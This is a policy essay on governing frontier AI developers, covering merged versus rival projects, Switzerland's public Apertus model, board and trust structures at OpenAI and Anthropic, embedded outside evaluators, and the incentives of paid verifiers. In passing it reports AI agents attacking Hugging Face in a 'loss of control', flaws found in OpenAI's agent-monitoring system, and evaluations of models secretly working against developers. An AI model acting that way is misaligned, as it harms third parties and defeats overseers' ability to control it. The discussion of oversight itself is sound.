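A strong argument for centralisation is that separate projects create more chances for a fatal mistake. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that permanently escapes human control. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single, equally careful project. A project without rivals might also be more careful, since it could stop to investigate a warning sign without being overtaken.

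But the five risks probably wouldn't be independent. Companies use similar methods and hire from the same group of researchers, so a flaw in one model is likely to appear in the others. If all five would succeed or fail together, the total risk would still be 5%. A merged project might also be careless in ways that nobody outside could notice. The calculation gives a reason to limit the number of projects but doesn't show how much safer a merger would be.

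The case against merging AI projects depends partly on how likely AI with the wrong goals is to cause a catastrophe. The Forethought paper opposing a merger puts the chance below 10% and says a higher figure could change its conclusion. It also says the conclusion would be wrong if regulation couldn't slow a race between companies, or if only a merged project could be secure. The disagreement over a single project is therefore partly about whether accidents or dictators are more dangerous.

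The Intelsat proposal is meant to reduce both dangers by giving several states control of a monopoly. It tentatively favours such a project over well-regulated private companies, mainly because the project could slow down at critical moments, and even a pause of a few months might be valuable. Each member would fear domination by the others, so would insist on checks. Forethought adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country.

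An international project would address the fear of concentrated power better than a purely American one. But the United States would still control ordinary decisions, and a monopoly would remove the rival developers who might expose abuse if all the governments took part in it. The founders would also have to persuade China to accept the training limit, or the project would still be in a race. Forethought doesn't plan to continue this research, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), so questions such as how to enforce the treaty remain open.

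### A public alternative to corporate AI

Governments can also challenge corporate control without taking over or merging the companies. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, proposes federally funded models that anyone could use. These models would compete with private AI much as a public health insurance plan would compete with private insurers.

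Such a plan limits private power because users could switch to the public model if a company raised its prices or made its own model favour its owner's politics. To keep users, companies would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards. Elected officials could also debate how the public model should treat copyrighted work, or which police forces and hospitals may use it for sensitive purposes. The essay calls for a transparent and accountable agency to run the service, since a government could bias a model too.

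In Switzerland, the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built a model called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The project began because the country already had a large publicly funded computer, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The builders wanted to keep control over a technology they expected to become more important, and to show that a large model could respect the public interest.

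In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,800 languages. This model is the larger of the two original Apertus versions. The team left out websites whose owners had refused to let AI companies collect their text. It published the weights, training code and instructions for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check what went into the model and make their own versions.

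People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, and its community manager knew of at least 70 outside organisations or projects using it, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. Apertus gives the canton an alternative to sending private information to a commercial provider. A group in Singapore has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages.

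Apertus is much less useful as a counterweight to the most powerful AI. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it appeared in September 2025. In the builders' own tests, the model also scored well below open competitors of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, improved on this but barely narrowed the gap with a commercial system. The Zurich agency Liip tested both in a service that answers questions about the city. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that Apertus rose from 40% to 59% on one measure of answer quality, while the commercial system rose from 70% to 87%.

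The difference in scale is also large. Training a model takes roughly six computing operations per parameter per token. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, version 1.5 added another two trillion tokens, which raises the total to about 7 × 10²⁴. This is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fourteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model.

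Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss Apertus team, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Apertus can reduce dependence on companies for everyday work, but it can't help a government match a developer whose unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking or military planning.

Catching up would require far more money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, which few countries could afford alone. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

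A public model at the frontier would also have to give up some of the openness that makes Apertus easy to trust, because anyone, including terrorists, could download published weights. If the government kept the weights secret, users would depend on the agency that ran the model, and the agency's leaders would need the same outside checks as the head of a private AI company.

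## Checks placed inside the companies

An AI company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, but shareholders usually elect the board, and they profit from the company's growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give some of that control to people with a duty to the public. Since the summer of 2026, they have also let outside evaluators work inside their offices. A company can introduce such checks without a law, but it may be able to remove them just as easily.

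### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board kept legal control of the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Investors couldn't vote the directors out.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving the public almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving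 the board.

Helen Toner, one of the three, later accused Altman of withholding information and misleading the board about safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overturned the dismissal, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's support. Forethought expects workers to restrain a dangerous leader by refusing to cooperate, but OpenAI's workers threatened to do this to protect Altman from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

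### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI later wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. It needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because they protect charitable assets. On 28 October 2025, in return for commitments from the company, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection and Rob Bonta of California announced a memorandum of understanding with it.

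OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of such a company may pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects, along with shareholders' profits. Directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, but they usually don't have to. OpenAI's commitments are stricter, because its directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

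The Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the agreement, can't join the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

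The Foundation is less independent of the company than this suggests. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Even then, the same people could hold most of the seats on both boards.

OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. This gives her time to object or go to court, but not the power to veto the changes. Members of the public generally can't enforce a charity's duties themselves. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, but only if they hold at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.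 Someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares couldn't bring that claim.

Bonta has shown he is willing to take OpenAI to court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI therefore can't quietly abandon its promises to the two states, but those promises constrain it only as far as the attorneys general are interested in enforcing them.

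### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and whose backgrounds are in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some directors. The number of directors it could elect grew over time and as the company raised more money.

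The Trust has used this power to choose directors such as Jay Kreps, the head of the data company Confluent. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, joined the seven-member board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. If these directors agreed, they could outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive. The trustees advise the company's leaders on important decisions, particularly about AI's risks and effects on society, but don't run the company. They can also replace the directors they have elected.

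When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, was joining the Trust, it explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. This method protects trustees from investors who want higher profits, but it also means that no voter, legislator or court chooses the people who can hold Anthropic's directors to account. Hardly anyone outside the company can hold the trustees themselves to account.

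A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental structure and made the required majority rise as the Trust gained power. Its public description of the Trust doesn't give the percentages. The percentages matter more if Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in November 2026, because people with no attachment to its mission could then acquire the votes.

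The LessWrong forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns that unpublished details of the trust agreement could leave the trustees without real power. It adds that even a strong agreement might not reflect who holds power in practice, as OpenAI's dispute showed. The Trust has since obtained its board majority, which answers part of the criticism, but it hasn't publicly used that majority against the wishes of Anthropic's management, staff and investors.

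### Evaluators who work inside the company

Directors and the public both depend heavily on managers to tell them what is happening. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei noted that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

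He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Altman called employee-like access a great idea and promised that "we will do the same".

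Six employees of METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, were working at Anthropic by 15 October, 33 days after the essay appeared. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also created an intermediate level of access that lets evaluators see more and publish without its permission.

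According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR can't normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models, because evaluators may also work for competitors and Anthropic fears leaks. For the same reason, METR's embedded team can't share its work with METR colleagues who have other projects with the company.

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in July and August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher, and the two found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary.

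On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is studying alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

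In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes Apollo's terms. The table compares them with METR's position at Anthropic and the earlier pilot.

| | Pilot at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Similar to internal risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff |
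| Publication | Broad summary | METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices; no company veto | Two reports; information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators couldn't disclose that it had | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of material; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

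Apollo's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem might mention it to a colleague on Slack, but probably wouldn't report it through a channel that OpenAI monitors.

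OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic requires that embedded evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. But both companies choose their evaluators, so even an evaluator that needs no fee may depend on being invited back.

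### What METR found with inside access

A separate METR investigation at Anthropic, which began before the embedded programme, is the best evidence that such access can reveal something important. For about 11 weeks METR studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up.

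METR put the plausible range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The unreleased models made it much harder to believe that one model had made an unusual jump while the underlying pace hadn't changed. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued this, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A regulator who tested only products on sale would have missed the evidence against it.

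Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The concern about helping competitors go faster is serious, but it applies more to the public than to a government agency that could read the full report in secret.

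Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She could publish that opinion, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do about it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

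Each signatory to the accord promised four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes. First, the company would monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. Second, an internal team would check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that the company corrects the problems.

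The last layer would address a weakness of embedded evaluators, who can find a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. But the accord specifies nothing that would make the committee independent of the chief executive. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose an auditor and agree on what that auditor will see.

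When Trump was asked whether the accord was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding." Basu (2026) summarised the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

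The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord's flexibility and suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. But a company that announced it was leaving the accord wouldn't be deceiving anyone, so the threat works better against secret breaches than against withdrawal.

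Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA com apoio de gigantes* (2026) reported that when the accord was signed, Trump was considering Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI "czar". On 4 October he named Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The accord gives no official the power to inspect or penalise a company. OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced the four assessors in November. In December officials were still discussing dates for the rest.

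### Would the checks survive a dispute?

Supporters of internal checks can point out that these checks are already working, while the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. METR staff were inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised access, and could see models that the public couldn't. Waiting for a perfectly independent regulator would have left the companies as the only source of information about those models.

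OpenAI's 2023 dispute doesn't refute this, because Altman's dismissal tested a board's power to remove a leader, which is much harder to use than a right to look at data. The directors also made their task harder by explaining so little. If evaluators had published evidence of the safety problems that Toner described, employees might have been less willing to follow Altman to Microsoft.

But the dispute shows the risk of relying on a formal right when using it would go against the interests of everyone the company needs. A Trust-appointed majority could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive and then face a similar revolt by staff and investors. Evaluators have even less protection. OpenAI could decline to renew its agreement with Apollo when the four months end, and no law would require it to give any other evaluator access.

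Amodei has asked Congress to make embedded evaluators a central part of AI legislation. A law could require a company to keep admitting evaluators even after they publish something damaging. It could also let them send unredacted findings to a public authority with the power to act, as the FRONTIER Act would for its licensed verifiers.

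## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

Critics of private verification expect a verifier to go easy on a company that chose it, pays it and can replace it. This is Weil's main objection to the American bills. Supporters reply that the risk of losing its licence and reputation will keep a verifier strict. Hadfield and Clark want government to audit private regulators and remove the bad ones.

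A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a verifier discovers that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. If it reports this, the developer will hire someone else, and the verifier will lose $15 million in future profit. If it keeps quiet and the government finds out, it will lose its licence, which is worth $60 million in future profit from all its clients. Call the chance of being caught p. Keeping quiet costs the verifier $60 million × p on average, so leniency pays if

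15 > 60p, which means p < 25%.

Critics think p will usually be low, because disasters are rare and officials lack the expertise to spot a bad assessment. Supporters think a competent licensing agency can keep p high enough. The calculation assumes verifiers care only about money, which is unfair to many of them. But a developer that can choose its verifier may pass over the honest ones, so even a few lenient firms could win much of the business.

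### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied an audit system that the state's High Court had introduced in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

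Almost nobody checked the auditors' work, although the system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

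The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
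4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some factories that were still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

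Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

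The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Honest reports probably changed a factory's behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. An IVO's report would likewise have little effect if the Commerce Department ignored it.

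Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise that step. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Checks alone would also be weak, because factories that wanted a favourable report would still choose lenient auditors.

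The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The trial is strong evidence that the way companies hire and pay auditors can corrupt audit reports, and that a government can correct this. It is weaker evidence about how well the same remedy would work for AI. Engineers could measure a factory's smoke again and compare the two numbers, but an AI test is harder to repeat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that small differences in a model's version, or even in the timing of a test, can substantially change the result. A second tester would need an unchanged copy of the model and full records of the first test. Even then, repeating an attempt to break the model's safeguards would be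 easier than repeating a judgement that the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Re-checks also deter false reporting less when a verifier files few reports. If each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who files false reports on ten factories has an 89% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while a verifier that files two false reports on its only AI client has a 36% chance. A frontier AI scheme would therefore have to re-check a much larger share of reports to deter false ones as strongly.

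### More competition among credit rating agencies

Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve the ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined what happened as a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

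Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share was higher, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings became a worse guide to bond prices. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as companies with good ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

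Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch did well as in others, so it doesn't seem that Fitch simply did well where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the older agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations.

The AI verifier in the example has the same problem. Its licence is worth $60 million because it has four clients worth $15 million each. If rivals take two of those clients, it has only $30 million to lose, and leniency towards one client is profitable if the chance of being caught, p, is below 50%. With n equally valuable clients, leniency towards one is profitable if p is below 1/n. A verifier with a single client is certain to lose that client if it reports honestly, but loses it only with probability p if it is lenient. Frontier AI has so few developers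 that many verifiers might have only one or two as clients.

The evidence from credit ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the same market and found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. Findings on government debt ratings are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after competition from Fitch increased, but lower ones after competition from DBRS, a smaller agency, increased. It also reports that pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to win business with generous ratings.

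None of these studies changed who paid. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, came closer by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Credit ratings are like AI assessments in that a bad judgement may not come to light for years. They are less like the regulatory market Hadfield and Clark describe, because regulators relied on rating agencies without requiring any particular level of accuracy. The evidence from credit ratings therefore weakens the argument that reputation alone will keep verifiers honest, but it doesn't rule out competition among verifiers whose work a government actually checks.

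### Boeing's own inspectors and Europe's implant certifiers

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had approved much of the design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees.

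A 2020 investigative report by a House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Some employees in this role also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator, and didn't tell the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

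Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees and by banning managers from interfering with their work. Boeing still pays them. Lawmakers evidently thought that control over who does the checking mattered even if the company kept paying the checkers.

An IVO would be more independent of an AI developer than these employees were of Boeing. The employees were more like risk assessors on a developer's own staff. The conflict of interest also wasn't the only cause of the failure. Boeing withheld information about the software from the FAA itself, and an outside verifier without that information could have missed the danger too. The case is most useful as a warning to government, because the FAA had delegated so much that it no longer knew which parts of the design needed its attention.

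The European system for medical devices is more like the IVO model. Governments designate private certifiers, and manufacturers choose one and pay it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from 1997. PIP was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

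PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and the way certifiers earned their money may have made the deception easier. A certifier that made surprise visits would have risked losing clients to one that didn't. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make such visits, though they had to act on signs that a device might be unsafe. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

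The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory, at least once every five years. Manufacturers can no longer escape them by switching certifiers, so certifiers have one less way to compete by being lenient. AI legislation could do the same by setting a minimum set of tests and a minimum level of access for every verifier.

### Public inspection of company auditors

American public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million for auditing and consulting. Andersen earned billions of dollars a year from other clients, so it stood to lose far more than Enron's fees by tolerating false accounts. Enron still produced false accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

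Reputation may fail in such a case partly because the people who do the work face different incentives from the firm as a whole. Enron was a small part of Andersen's income but a very large part of its Houston office's business. A verifier for AI could have the same problem if a manager's bonus or promotion depended on keeping one developer happy.

Congress left companies free to choose their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work. The PCAOB is a private non-profit supervised by the SEC and funded by fees from listed companies and brokers. Its staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, examining a sample of each firm's audits.

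Some governments refused to let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors it could inspect with those it could not. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. He found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, apparently because investors trusted the figures more.

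This research measures honesty less directly than the Gujarat trial did, because nobody produced a second, correct set of accounts. But it is encouraging for supporters of private verification, because inspection seems to improve the work of auditors even when their clients still hire and pay them.

Inspectors need protection from the firms they inspect. Staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained stolen lists of the audits that the audit oversight board planned to inspect, and used them to revise their paperwork before the inspections. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's case. An AI agency would also have to keep secret which assessments it planned to repeat.

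Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw a verifier's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards. Its task would be harder than the PCAOB's, because accountants have had decades to agree on what a proper audit includes.

### What would make leniency unprofitable

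The table applies the main remedies one at a time to the verifier with $15 million to gain and $60 million to lose. All the numbers are invented.

| Remedy | What changes | Leniency pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 25% |
| Random assignment | The developer can't replace the verifier, so leniency gains only $3 million in side payments or later work | 5% |
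| Pooled fees, but the developer still chooses | Nothing, because a lenient verifier still keeps its client | 25% |
| Rotation | The verifier must leave after one more year instead of three, so leniency gains $5 million | 8.3% |
| Re-checks | The actual chance of being caught rises | 25% |
| Liability | Leniency adds an expected $5 million in damages | 16.7% |

Random assignment has the largest effect because it removes the verifier's main reason to please the developer. The remaining $3 million represents other favours, such as a consulting contract or a well-paid job. Banning such contracts and making the verifier's staff wait before joining the developer would reduce that amount further.

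Pooling developers' fees in a central fund does little if each developer still picks its verifier, because a strict verifier will lose clients and their fees. The fund does stop a developer from raising or cutting the fee according to the result, and it can pay enough for proper testing. The flat fee in Gujarat mattered partly because factories had been paying auditors less than it cost to do an honest audit.

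Rotation is less reliable than it appears in the table. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three consecutive years, and the auditors still lied. A verifier that must leave one client soon needs another, and a reputation for leniency can help it find one. Each new verifier also has to spend time learning how the developer's systems work. After Enron, Congress considered making companies rotate their audit firms and chose not to, although three former SEC chairmen supported the idea.

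Re-checks raise p, the chance that a lenient report is exposed, without changing what the verifier gains from leniency. Suppose officials repeat one assessment in five, as in Gujarat, and a repeat exposes leniency 80% of the time. A single lenient report then has a 16% chance of exposure, so leniency is still profitable. Repeating one in three raises the chance to about 27%, which is just enough to make leniency unprofitable. Re-checks also supply the information that Bova and colleagues' "vigilant" payments depend on.

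The table's liability figure assumes a 5% chance that leniency leads to harm and a court makes the verifier pay $100 million for it, which adds $5 million to the expected cost of leniency. A small non-profit couldn't pay $100 million, so liability would fully deter it from leniency only if it carried insurance and its insurer checked its work.

The calculation also assumes that the government always revokes the licence of a verifier it catches. If it does so only half the time, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. Officials may well hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms hold one. Fines would help, because an agency can fine a verifier without putting it out of business.

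Combining remedies would be safer than relying on any one of them. With random assignment and re-checks of one report in three, the verifier in the example would have a 27% chance of being caught, when a 5% chance would be enough to deter it. The margin leaves room for error, since nobody will know the true numbers.

### Pay rules in the American laws and proposals

California's ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year or give up verification. The state is also unlikely to notice a lenient IVO, because IVOs don't have to send it their findings. But a favourable report has little legal effect under SB 813, so the developer gains little from leniency.

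The FRONTIER Act does more to deter leniency. Its rule that an IVO must lose its licence over a problem it missed would give officials less room to hesitate. But the bill sets no minimum number of extra assessments, and if an administration ordered none, a lenient IVO would have almost no chance of being caught.

The bill does little about the other side of the calculation, since a developer could presumably replace a strict IVO with another licensed one. Its shield against lawsuits also removes almost all of the $5 million that liability adds in the example. The bill's separate annual audits are even weaker in one respect, because the auditors don't need a licence and so can't be punished by losing one.

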